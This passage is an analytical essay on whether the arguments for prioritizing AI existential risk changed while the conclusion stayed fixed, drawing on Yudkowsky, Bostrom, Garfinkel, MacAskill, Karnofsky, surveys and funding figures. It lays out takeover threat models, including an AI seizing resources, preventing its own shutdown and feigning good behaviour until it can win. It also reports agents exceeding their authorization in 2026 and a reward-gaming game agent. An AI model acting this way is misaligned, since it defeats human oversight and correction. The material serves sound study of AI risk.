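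### Yudkowsky's own bottom line

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about a conclusion he had fixed too early. He had loved technology since childhood. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources, which *Raised in Technophilia* describes as a major influence. By 1997 he thought he could prove that building a superintelligence was right. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that possibility. If life does have a meaning, he thought, people have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to do so.

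Yudkowsky was good at refuting arguments but didn't try to refute this one. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he blames this on his habit of asking whether he was allowed to believe what he liked, and whether he was forced to believe what he disliked.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates his first doubt to 2000. It occurred to him that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life was meaningless, which would give them a motive to oppose his project. He treated this as a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory. By 2001 he was working on how to give an AI good goals, which he called Friendly AI, as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless.

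By then he had given up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous. He dropped an earlier idea for a vast open-source AI project, but he still meant to start writing code as soon as his institute had the money and thought researchers should share everything. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, so he never faced a shock big enough to make him rethink the plan. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes himself in this period as "finding new justifications for just the same plan he pursued before".

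A science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a device that forced a chosen outcome to happen without thinking, changed his mind. Comparing the device with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process could steer towards any outcome, good or bad. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

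According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky decided in late 2002 that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code. He still aimed to build AI, but he gave up the plan to start at once and began trying to find out what he would need to know first.

An observer in 2001 would have seen Yudkowsky's reasons change while his plan stayed much the same, and would have been right to suspect the plan. But this is one case, which he picked because it taught him a lesson, and he tells it from memory. He writes that he is unsure what order the events came in, "let alone what year", and that he can't stand to read his old writing. A commenter thought most of the events had happened about a year earlier than he said.

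The case also bears directly on the charge against AI risk prioritization, since Yudkowsky helped found the field. His love of technology led him to think people should build AI as fast as possible, so it can't easily explain why he later thought AI was dangerous. This counts in his favour. But AI risk prioritization is a claim about importance, and he seems to have believed throughout that superintelligence mattered more than anything else he could work on. He first took this as a reason to hurry and later as a reason to be careful.

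### What a critic would need to show

To apply the warning to AI risk, a critic needs evidence about what first fixed the conclusion. A change in the reasons people give isn't enough, since the curious inquirer could learn that the blue stamp was a forgery and still find that the other signs favour B.

Under Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, the critic must show that something with little bearing on the truth made people favour prioritizing AI risk, and that it then biased their search for reasons. The causes Garfinkel suggested, such as the fun of talking about AI, are candidates for that first influence. To support them, we would want to know what people believed before they met the arguments, and whether they had read anything on the other side. Someone who was fascinated by intelligent machines at fifteen and concluded at twenty-five that they were the world's most important problem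 looks rather like the clever arguer, whereas someone who planned to work on malaria and changed careers after reading Bostrom looks more like the inquirer. There may be many people of the second kind, since effective altruists often switch causes.

Even the reader of Bostrom might later become a clever arguer. Suppose that after five years she stops believing the argument that convinced her. By then she works in AI safety, as do most of her friends, so she has new motives to keep the conclusion. The critic should therefore also ask whether she compared AI with malaria and pandemics again when the argument failed, or only looked for another argument for prioritizing AI.

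## Which arguments for putting AI risk first have changed?

Someone who went into AI safety after reading Bostrom in 2015 probably accepted one particular argument. To tell whether she later stopped accepting it but kept the conclusion, we need to know which of its steps people gave up and what replaced them.

### The classic argument

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made what people now call the classic argument when they were founding the field. Ngo's version of it in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* has roughly these steps:

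1. Someone builds an AI about as capable as a person.
2. It quickly becomes far more capable than any person, by redesigning itself or by running on more hardware.
3. It acts as if it were trying to get as much as possible of some quantity, because any other way of choosing would be irrational.
4. That quantity isn't what people want. Nobody can write down a precise description of human values, and a machine doesn't come to share them just by being intelligent.
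5. Whatever the AI is after, it will get more of it by controlling resources and preventing anyone from switching it off, so it takes control.
6. By the time people notice the problem, the AI is too powerful to correct, and they lose most of what they value.

Step 4 relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Step 5 relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a few subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems. It would have a reason to acquire money, because it could use it to hire research assistants and pay for computers.

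The speed in step 2 matters a great deal. The discontinuity assumption is the premise that AI capability will jump suddenly rather than grow gradually. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that the case in *Superintelligence* depended on it in three places:

- It lets a single AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a lead to take over the world. For that, the AI must be far ahead of every other AI as well as every person.
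- It rules out trial and error. If AI improved gradually, people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems.
- It makes a treacherous turn likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. Without a jump, some weaker AI would presumably have tried to deceive people and failed, which would have warned them.

A very fast rise could have some of the same effects as a jump. Suppose AI capability doubles every *D* months and the leading project is *L* months ahead of the next one. The leader's AI is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody can measure capability on a single scale, but the example shows how a modest lead could become decisive without a jump.

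*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* separates the two ideas. Progress is discontinuous only if AI's capabilities, or the rate at which they improve, jump suddenly. Bostrom's diagram shows two jumps in the rate of improvement, one when AI reaches human level and another when AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

This may be why readers disagree about what Bostrom assumed. On an online forum, one commenter couldn't remember the book relying on a jump in capability, only on extremely fast progress after human level. Another replied that most of the book was about one project taking control, which seems impossible unless that project surges ahead. Adamczewski's reading is fair if a discontinuity can be a sudden change of speed, but too strong if it means that AI goes from harmless to all-powerful overnight.

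### Why fewer people expect a jump

Most technologies improve gradually, because each depends on many smaller inventions and usually works fairly well without some of them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives the example of guns, which started out worse than crossbows and improved over centuries. It also gives two exceptions. Aircraft arrived suddenly, partly because few people were working on them and partly because there are few intermediate steps between gliding and flying. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until several breakthroughs are in place.

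AI is so valuable that many people are working on it, so it is unlikely to resemble early aircraft. The dispute is about whether it resembles nuclear weapons, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. He thought that once an AI starts improving the abilities it uses to improve itself, the process should either stall or accelerate rapidly, and that steady growth would take an unlikely coincidence. He also pointed out that people are vastly more capable than chimpanzees despite sharing about 95% of their DNA, which weakly suggests that intelligence has a threshold.

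*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines reasons to expect a jump, including the comparison with other apes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can.) One weakness in the comparison is that evolution favoured intelligence only indirectly, by selecting for survival and reproduction, whereas AI developers aim at it directly. AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but it called the topic controversial.

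The group also interviewed four researchers who expected people to solve AI safety without special help from effective altruists. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, all four found the traditional arguments relatively unconvincing and thought a jump was relatively unlikely. Because the group had picked them for their optimism, we can't infer what most researchers thought.

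A person could also have relied on the assumption without thinking it probable. One reader of Adamczewski's post believed that many people who were motivated by the possibility of a jump thought it less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. If someone like that lowers her estimate from 40% to 20%, she still has her original reason, but it is weaker.

### A gradual loss of control

The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still worried about AI's goals. On Adamczewski's account, they argued that human values will slowly lose their influence over the future if people use advanced AI throughout the economy before solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI try to do what people want. He thought they were undecided about whether to call this an existential risk.

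In Ngo's description of how it might happen, AIs come to run the most important companies and earn most of the money. A company or country that slows down to check its AIs' goals loses to competitors that don't. The AIs' decisions become too complicated for people to judge, and eventually people can no longer correct the AIs. The classic argument requires one AI to be far ahead of all the others, but this one only requires AIs as a group to be ahead of people.

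The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said in an interview that many of the most prominent people were no longer making Bostrom's arguments. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* interprets this as a claim that the old and new arguments share little besides their conclusion, and disagrees with that claim. It points out that Christiano also expected explosive progress once AI reached human level. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen before then, and Christiano thought that AI would already have changed the world very substantially by that point.

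The two sides therefore share a good deal, but not the part of the argument that leads to catastrophe. If Christiano is right, the first AI with human abilities will arrive in a world full of other capable AIs, and people will have had years of experience with their faults. Garfinkel made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He contrasted gradual progress with what he called the "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly outclasses everyone. If progress is gradual, people should see AI fail in small ways before it can fail disastrously. He compared this to climate change, which people have handled badly but would have handled worse if it had happened overnight.

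A defender of the gradual argument therefore has to explain why people would see the trouble coming and still not fix it. One reader of Adamczewski's post suggested that early AIs might be visibly misaligned, hard to correct and still useful. We can imagine a company that knows its sales software misleads customers a little and keeps it because it sells more than honest software. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with every government drawing a different lesson. That reader felt confident that progress was slow enough only if it took about 200 years.

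These stories are plausible, but the classic argument didn't need them, because in its scenario people never get a second chance. Christiano and Grace gave up one of its main premises and argued for a similar conclusion in a different way, so their argument replaces the classic one.

### Where the wrong goals come from

People have also changed their reasons for expecting AI to have bad goals. Advocates of the classic argument said that nobody could write down what people value. Garfinkel objected that nobody can write down how to recognise a face either, yet machines learn to do it from examples. Perhaps they can learn what people want in the same way.

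The newer worry is that training might not give an AI the intended goal even if its designers knew exactly what they wanted. Ngo calls this the target loading problem and illustrates it with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors wrote about the same danger in machine learning, using the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that pursues an objective of its own. Researchers now usually distinguish outer alignment (training a system towards what people really want) from inner alignment (ensuring the system adopts the goal it was trained towards).

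Bales and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. Researchers wanted an AI to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles to keep collecting them. The reward was wrong, so this was a failure of outer alignment. Other researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Training had taught it a habit that was useful only in the places where it had trained.

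Two commenters on the forum disagreed about whether inner alignment is a refinement of the classic argument. One said it is, because researchers had only divided the old problem into two levels, and an AI's values have to match what people want at both. The other thought it was a separate problem, since a project could solve either one and still fail at the other.

The answer depends on how we word step 4. If the premise is that nobody can write down human values, inner alignment is a different premise. If the premise is that the AI will probably end up with goals people didn't intend, inner alignment is one more reason to believe it, and the rest of the argument can stay the same. The second wording seems better because the later steps depend only on the goals the AI ends up with, so we can call this change a refinement.

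A refinement can still help preserve a conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that designers will train an AI towards the wrong thing. She lowers this to 30% because of Garfinkel's point about faces. She then learns about inner alignment and gives it a 30% chance of failing too. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so her reasons have changed but she is almost exactly as worried as before.

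The newer argument also partly answers another of Garfinkel's objections. People often argued that most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to do something terrible. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects aeroplanes to fly like that. To predict how a technology will turn out, we have to look at how people make it, and the work on inner alignment does this for AI. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* likewise starts from the way developers train models. It cites preliminary evidence that models sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and adds that this was not yet dangerous.

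Step 3 has become weaker. The researchers Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah disputed the idea that an advanced AI must behave as if it were maximising something. A forum commenter who was worried about inner alignment compared relying on the idea to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole, which may be true but is not why anyone worries about bombs.

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2021 whose argument did not rely on strict maximising. He summarised it the following year in a talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He argued that companies will want to build systems that make plans and pursue goals because such systems are very useful, and that training might produce them even if nobody intends it. Drexler thought that people could and should build very capable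 AI without such goals.

Bales and colleagues' survey also shows that the sudden jump has become much less central to the argument. They treat it separately, as one reason to expect very capable AI. They say AIs might also gain power because people can copy software cheaply and run huge numbers of AIs, or because people willingly hand over power, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

### Dangers that don't depend on bad goals

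Ngo's list of six arguments includes the classic argument, the target loading problem and the gradual loss of control, which he calls the prosaic alignment problem because it concerns AI built with familiar methods. The other three are quite different:

- The human safety problem is that no person would be safe with absolute power. An AI that faithfully served even a very kind person could still end badly, because that person's values might drift over a very long time.
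- Misuse and vulnerabilities cover harm from AI that does exactly what it is told. It could help someone invent terrible weapons or run a dictatorship with automatic surveillance, or a software bug could ruin a huge project such as an attempt to engineer the climate.
- The argument from large impacts has a weak and a strong version. The weak one is that AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution, so it is worth trying to steer. The strong one is that people control the world because they are the most intelligent species on it, and will lose control to machines that are more intelligent unless they find a reliable way to prevent it.

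Adamczewski added two dangers that don't depend on alignment. AI could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could gradually force everyone to give up things they value. He thought these dangers, along with misuse, were rarely existential in scale. A reader commented that it wasn't clear why they were special to AI, since any important technology could cause them. If they aren't, someone mainly worried about war might do better to work on preventing war in general.

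These arguments add to the classic argument without replacing any of its steps, since a person can accept them and still expect a sudden takeover. Garfinkel also changed his emphasis, giving relatively more weight than before to the danger of instability between states.

### How new were the new arguments?

In comments on his post, Ngo listed four changes he had noticed over the previous decade. People worried more about target loading. They talked less about AI improving itself and more about what would happen as hardware scaled up, and more of them expected gradual progress. They had come to see the prosaic alignment problem as more important and easier to work on. They had also criticised the idea that AI must be an insatiable maximiser. Ngo warned that he was new to the field and might be wrong.

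Garfinkel and Adamczewski described much the same shift as Ngo, but the three accounts aren't independent. Adamczewski wrote that many of his ideas were originally Garfinkel's, and he thanked Ngo for help with drafts. Ngo had cited Garfinkel's talk.

Wei Dai, who had been part of the early discussions, replied that many of the "new" arguments were old and that people had failed to write them up or emphasise them. For example, he saw coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as an attempt to deal with the human safety problem. He also said that he and others had wanted a single power to control the world partly because they feared that competition between many AIs would end badly, which is close to the worry about gradual loss of control. Another reader of Adamczewski's post questioned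 the division into old and new for a different reason. This reader said that the recent worry about arms races assumes that someone can win by getting ahead quickly, which sounds rather like the old assumption of a jump.

Dai's reply weakens the suspicion that people invented new arguments after the old one failed, at least for those who were there from the start, but it doesn't show that the reasons stayed the same. If someone has two arguments and the one she relied on most fails, she now relies on the other, however old it is. Dai agreed that the changes Ngo listed were real and more than a matter of emphasis.

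Ngo later wrote in a note on the post that he now saw the classic argument, target loading, prosaic alignment and the strong argument from large impacts as facets of one "second species" argument. He also no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem.

This makes the history look more continuous, but partly because the second species argument is so general that it covers both a machine that takes over in an afternoon and an economy that slips out of human control over fifty years. Almost any two arguments will look like versions of one argument if we leave out enough detail. A better test of continuity is whether someone's old argument still supports its conclusion without the premise she has given up. Without a sudden jump or something almost as fast, the classic argument doesn't explain why people can't learn from their mistakes.

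### Why the risk matters

People have also changed their reasons for caring so much about a catastrophe. The older argument relied heavily on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do because so many people could live then.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nanda (2022) argued that effective altruists didn't need this premise when they explained their views to newcomers. He thought it was enough to believe in at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance of one from biology. Nanda, who works on AI safety, called the usual discussion of longtermism "an unnecessary distraction". He wrote that he didn't really identify as a longtermist and that this had basically no important implications for what he did.

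A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean 80 million expected deaths. That makes the problem huge even without counting anyone in the distant future. But AI should come first only if extra money or work would reduce the risk by enough. Nanda's argument depends less on moral philosophy and more on forecasting, since someone who puts the chance at one in a million can reject it whatever they think about future people.

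*The basic argument for AI safety* makes a similar case with a shorter timeframe. It argues that people shouldn't ignore even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. One reader objected that people aren't ignoring the risk, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it. This objection concerns neglectedness, and it could be right even if the 1% figure is too.

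For someone who gives up longtermism and still puts AI first, the new moral premise replaces the old one. But not everyone who uses Nanda's argument has given up longtermism. In the comments on the forum version, a critic said the short pitch left out points essential to their own belief that existential risk was the best thing to work on. The person who replied agreed, but explained that most people who write such pitches are longtermists who want more people to work on the problem. A longtermist who makes the pitch is choosing the argument most likely to persuade, so a listener can't learn from it why that person believes the conclusion.

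### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

The newer arguments have not replaced the older ones. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, distinguishes a decisive risk, in which catastrophe comes abruptly, from an accumulative one, in which damage builds up gradually. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion as the classic argument, that a superintelligence with bad goals would cause catastrophe, but they argue that those goals would be strange, alien motives produced by machine learning.

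Researchers also disagree about whether AI progress will be gradual. Some still expect a sudden jump, something like a "brain in a box", if developers find a kind of AI very different from today's language models. Others reply that a weaker version of the new kind would come first.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows how much the two sides still share. One of the ten is that people will build highly competent AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these AIs will end up controlling the future. The paper lists both Christiano and Yudkowsky among those who have discussed this argument favourably. It also gives the counterargument that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which few people consider an existential risk.

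Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself further, is central to the debate again. People talked about it less after machine learning took off. In 2017 Yudkowsky said he would now treat it as only one part of a broader question about how quickly AI gains abilities, since programs had become much better at the board game Go without it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Later that month, a paper by 22 researchers included tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

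Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about what a self-improving machine would do in theory. The 2026 argument relies on companies' records of how much research their AIs already do, which outsiders can't easily check. Month-by-month growth in the AIs' share of the work also fits fast, continuous progress better than a sudden jump. So the idea of self-improving AI has returned without the earlier assumption of a sudden jump.

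AI companies also reported in 2026 that some of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had acted outside their authorization. Anyone who expected gradual progress would have predicted small failures like these. The failures make it more plausible that AI will do things its designers didn't want, but they also give people a chance to learn by trial and error, which the classic argument ruled out.

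### Refinements and replacements

| Change | When people made it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI talked about less as improving itself, and more as growing with hardware | by 2019 | Change of emphasis |
| Gradual loss of control instead of a sudden takeover | by 2019 | Replacement |
| Misuse, war and the erosion of values by competition | by 2019 | Addition |
| Training that produces the wrong goals | by 2019 | Refinement |
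| AI that pursues goals because this is useful, instead of because anything else is irrational | by 2021 | Refinement |
| Danger to people alive now instead of the value of future generations | by 2022 | Replacement for some, change of emphasis for others |
| Self-improvement again, now with company data | 2026 | Change of emphasis |
| Real cases of agents exceeding their authorization | 2026 | Refinement |

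The fifth row is the hardest to classify. Carlsmith gave a completely different reason for step 3, but he kept a weaker version of the step, that AI will pursue goals, and step 5 requires only that weaker version.

Which changes a person has made depends on what she first believed. Someone who was convinced in 2015 by arguments about a sudden jump in AI capabilities and the vast number of future people, and who now accepts neither, has replaced two premises and needs both new ones to be sound. Someone who, like Dai, already feared competition between many AIs may have lost one argument without having to replace it.

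## Did the conclusion stay fixed?

Someone who has replaced two of her premises may also have changed her conclusion without changing the words she uses for it. "AI risk comes first" can mean at least three things:

- Probability: AI has a high chance of causing an existential catastrophe, say within a century.
- Rank: the next dollar or year of work does more good on AI than on any other problem.
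- Share: AI should get a large part of the money and people that effective altruists can direct.

AI risk's probability, its rank among priorities and its share of the budget can each change without the others. If AI risk ranks first by a wide margin, its probability can fall a long way without changing its rank. Its rank can fall while its probability stays the same if donors have already funded the best opportunities. Two people who agree that AI risk comes first can disagree about whether to give it 20% or 90% of the budget, depending on how quickly they think returns will diminish.

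### Garfinkel and MacAskill

Garfinkel's estimate of the danger from AI fell a great deal. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his estimate of the risk of an existential accident had dropped roughly tenfold since Bostrom's book first convinced him. He had become more concerned about other dangers from AI, but not enough to offset that drop. About a year after the interview was recorded, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%.

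He still called AI safety and governance high-priority research areas, but not so clearly better than other good work that he would urge people to switch. He remembered a strong feeling among his colleagues a few years earlier that AI was by far the most urgent problem, and he thought he had held a similar view. So the meaning of "high priority" had weakened from something close to the only option to one of the best options.

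Garfinkel was ambivalent about how much effective altruists should favour AI over pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, but he was sure that society as a whole spent too little on AI risk. He thought that the studio behind the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had spent more on making and marketing it than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He proposed spending at least five times as much on that research as the studio had spent on the film.

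MacAskill's estimate fell even further. When readers of an online forum asked him in 2019 what he had recently changed his mind about, he gave a long list:

- He put total existential risk this century below 1%, down from about 20%.
- He thought AI was less likely to set off a burst of economic growth. He gave less than a 10% chance to anything as fast as the world economy doubling in six months because of AI.
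- He thought it much less likely that people today live at an unusually influential time.
- He worried much more about a war between great powers.
- He was more drawn to improving institutions and incentives, to making the future better as well as longer, and to saving money to give away much later.
- He was much more sceptical that anyone knew how to influence the distant future.

The list also included two changes of mind in philosophy, about metaphysics and moral uncertainty. He gave several reasons for the lower estimate of risk, including that he now put less weight on the classic argument.

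One reader pointed out that a figure below 1% is quite demanding. Someone who gives a 10% chance to transformative AI this century, and a 10% chance to extinction if it arrives, reaches 1% before counting any other danger. MacAskill answered that he thought such AI very likely would not arrive, and that people would very likely survive it if it did.

He nevertheless called work on AI "ultra-important". He thought it hardly mattered whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because either way society was far less concerned than it should be. He compared this to a carbon tax, where the choice between $50 and $200 doesn't really matter yet. He also agreed with a commenter that AI was plausibly a good way to influence society's values. But he granted that for people focused on the distant future, a lower risk made the alternatives more competitive. His estimate had fallen at least twentyfold and AI's lead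 over the alternatives had narrowed, but he still thought society should do much more.

He had warned readers that he might soon change many of these views again, and he did. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and of very rapid progress after that. He now works on preparing for it. Part of his reason was that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had predicted the spread of the coronavirus, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI better than people who expected long-run trends to continue. He had checked this only informally, and he said himself that expert forecasters don't share many of his views. His new research is largely about dangers other than an AI takeover, so his reasons for putting AI first again only partly match the ones he had given up.

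### Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky changed his mind in the other direction and came to worry about AI. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and later led Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He describes how his view changed in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He first met the idea in 2007, through people who shared Yudkowsky's views. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nobody could assume it would have good goals. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the worry, so he inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. In 2012 he published a long critique that included his best guess at those counterarguments. He thought advanced AI might work as a tool that people consult, not as an agent that pursues goals.

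In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on AI. He came to suspect that most researchers had no counterargument and had not taken an interest. The reception of *Superintelligence* was a stronger test. He had skimmed the book before it came out, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem of giving AI the right goals was real. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real.

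At that point Karnofsky thought the danger was greater than he had before, but he still didn't know whether AI deserved his money. Elon Musk had just made a large gift to the field, and he thought AI might no longer be neglected, because the developments that had convinced him might have convinced many other people too. He spent 2015 investigating who was working on the problem, and he came to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2016 he argued that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists.

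Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the largest funder in effective altruism did not start from its present conclusion. He argued against it in public for years, then changed his mind after one of his predictions failed. But he mostly learned from that failure that the experts had no rebuttal, which is weaker than learning that the argument is right. He also wrote that as his opinion of effective altruists improved, he came to trust their arguments more, so his change of mind is not a fully independent check on those arguments.

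### What a tenfold cut does to the ranking

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Suppose someone accepts both estimates, then loses faith in the classic argument and, like Garfinkel, cuts her estimate for AI tenfold. Her estimate for AI is now 1 in 100, less than a third of her estimate for pandemics.

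Whether AI stays first depends on how much of each risk an extra dollar would remove, a measure that combines neglectedness and tractability. The last column gives the smallest advantage AI would need to stay first.

| Risk from AI | Risk from engineered pandemics | Fraction of AI risk an extra dollar must remove, relative to pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | at least 0.3 times as much |
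| 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | at least 3.3 times as much |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 60 | at least 1.7 times as much |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | at least 0.3 times as much |

Before the cut, AI could come first even if it was somewhat harder to make progress on than pandemics. Now it has to be more than three times easier, unless her estimate for pandemics also falls.

There could be a good reason for both to fall. Garfinkel said that Ord's figure for AI was the only one he meaningfully disagreed with, but that he would probably lower the figures for other man-made dangers too. It seems really hard to kill virtually everyone, and civilisations have recovered from collapse before. Those reasons for doubt apply to several dangers at once, including pandemics, while doubt about whether AI will improve in a sudden jump applies only to AI.

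Estimates of other risks also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Ord later explained that much of the existential risk from climate change had come from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to emissions. He had thought there was about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5 degrees of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which makes very bad outcomes less likely. But it would be a lucky coincidence if new evidence lowered the estimated risk from pandemics just when AI would otherwise have lost first place.

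Neglectedness could also justify keeping AI first, though this argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI and $65 million to biosecurity, a ratio of about 5.4 to 1. If ten times the resources make progress ten times harder, a funder who thinks two problems equally tractable should divide its money in proportion to the risks. Ord's figures would then justify spending three times as much on AI as on pandemics, and the reduced figure would justify spending less than a third as much. This is only one funder, and governments also spend money on pandemic preparedness, so the global ratio could be very different. AI may also be more tractable. But someone who makes the tenfold cut and keeps AI first needs to argue either that global spending favours pandemics enough or that AI is sufficiently more tractable. MacAskill's point about the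 carbon tax isn't enough, because it shows that society should spend more on AI without comparing AI to pandemics.

### Right decisions from wrong estimates

Garfinkel suspected that effective altruists' confidence about AI had been badly miscalibrated, but he thought they might have made roughly the right decisions anyway. AI safety and governance were so neglected in 2017 that he doubted the movement had put too much into them. But he wrote that "we should still be nervous" if people had decided well despite such mistaken views.

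Suppose, for example, that the right amount to spend on AI each year is $1 billion if the risk is 10% and $100 million if it is 1%. In 2019, effective altruists spent roughly $40 million, so someone who believed the risk was 10% when it was really 1% would still have been right to want more spending. In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion, which would be about right if the risk is 10% but ten times too much if it is 1%. The mistake would have done no harm while the field was tiny, and nobody would have had a reason to find it, but it would become expensive as the budget grew.

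Garfinkel was also concerned that, on average, people had become less likely over the previous three years to expect sudden progress or very early AGI, and he couldn't find enough new evidence to explain the shift. People could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and some did. If the evidence had hardly changed, either the old views or the new ones were a mistake. He wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically," though he wasn't sure what, and the same people were still making the decisions.

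One reader of Garfinkel's post, who had talked to many of the same researchers since 2016, disputed its history and thought that few of them had changed their minds in any major way. Another reader said that Garfinkel's account matched their own experience better than the first reader's did. Memories of what a community used to believe are evidently unreliable, so it helps to look at what people wrote at the time.

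### Fifteen hundred or more opinions at a time

Respondents to the regular survey of effective altruists rate how much priority each cause should get, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. In 2015 they clearly put global health and poverty first. According to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, AI risk had the third-highest average in 2019, behind global poverty and research on how to choose causes. By 2024 AI was level with global health at the top, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which draws on about 1,850 responses. In that survey, 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health.

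If premise 2 is about the whole movement and means that AI always came first, it is therefore false. AI started well behind and rose to joint first place, and only animal welfare rose as steadily. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because AI kept rising throughout the years when many researchers gave up the sudden-jump argument. If losing that argument had mattered much to people's priorities, we would expect AI's rise to have at least paused.

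The charge fits the most committed members better. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a cause aimed at the long-term future, a category that includes AI, and 13% gave it only to a cause aimed at the near term. Among less engaged respondents, 26% gave it only to a long-term cause and 31% only to a near-term one.

In 2024, Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Even highly engaged respondents gave only 39% to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, and less engaged respondents gave 30%. Someone can evidently rate AI as a top priority and still want most of the resources to go elsewhere.

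The 2024 results also contain a small version of the pattern that worried Ngo. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with longtermism fell by only about a tenth of a point, while the priority of AI rose. One reader suggested that many people now prioritize AI because they expect it within ten years, and so no longer need an argument about future generations. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes. Longtermism therefore still goes together with prioritizing AI, even if people use other arguments with newcomers.

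### Where the money went

Funding changed faster than opinion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Its total giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, while its spending on AI more than doubled. So AI's share of the total must have grown, but by no more than about two-fifths (for example, from 20% to 28%). For 2026 it has set aside $175 million for charities that GiveWell recommends, less than a fifth of what it expects to commit to AI.

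Smaller funders can be even more concentrated. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants that year, and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The fund exists mainly to reduce global catastrophic risks, so its grants are better evidence of how AI ranks among those risks than of how AI compares with malaria.

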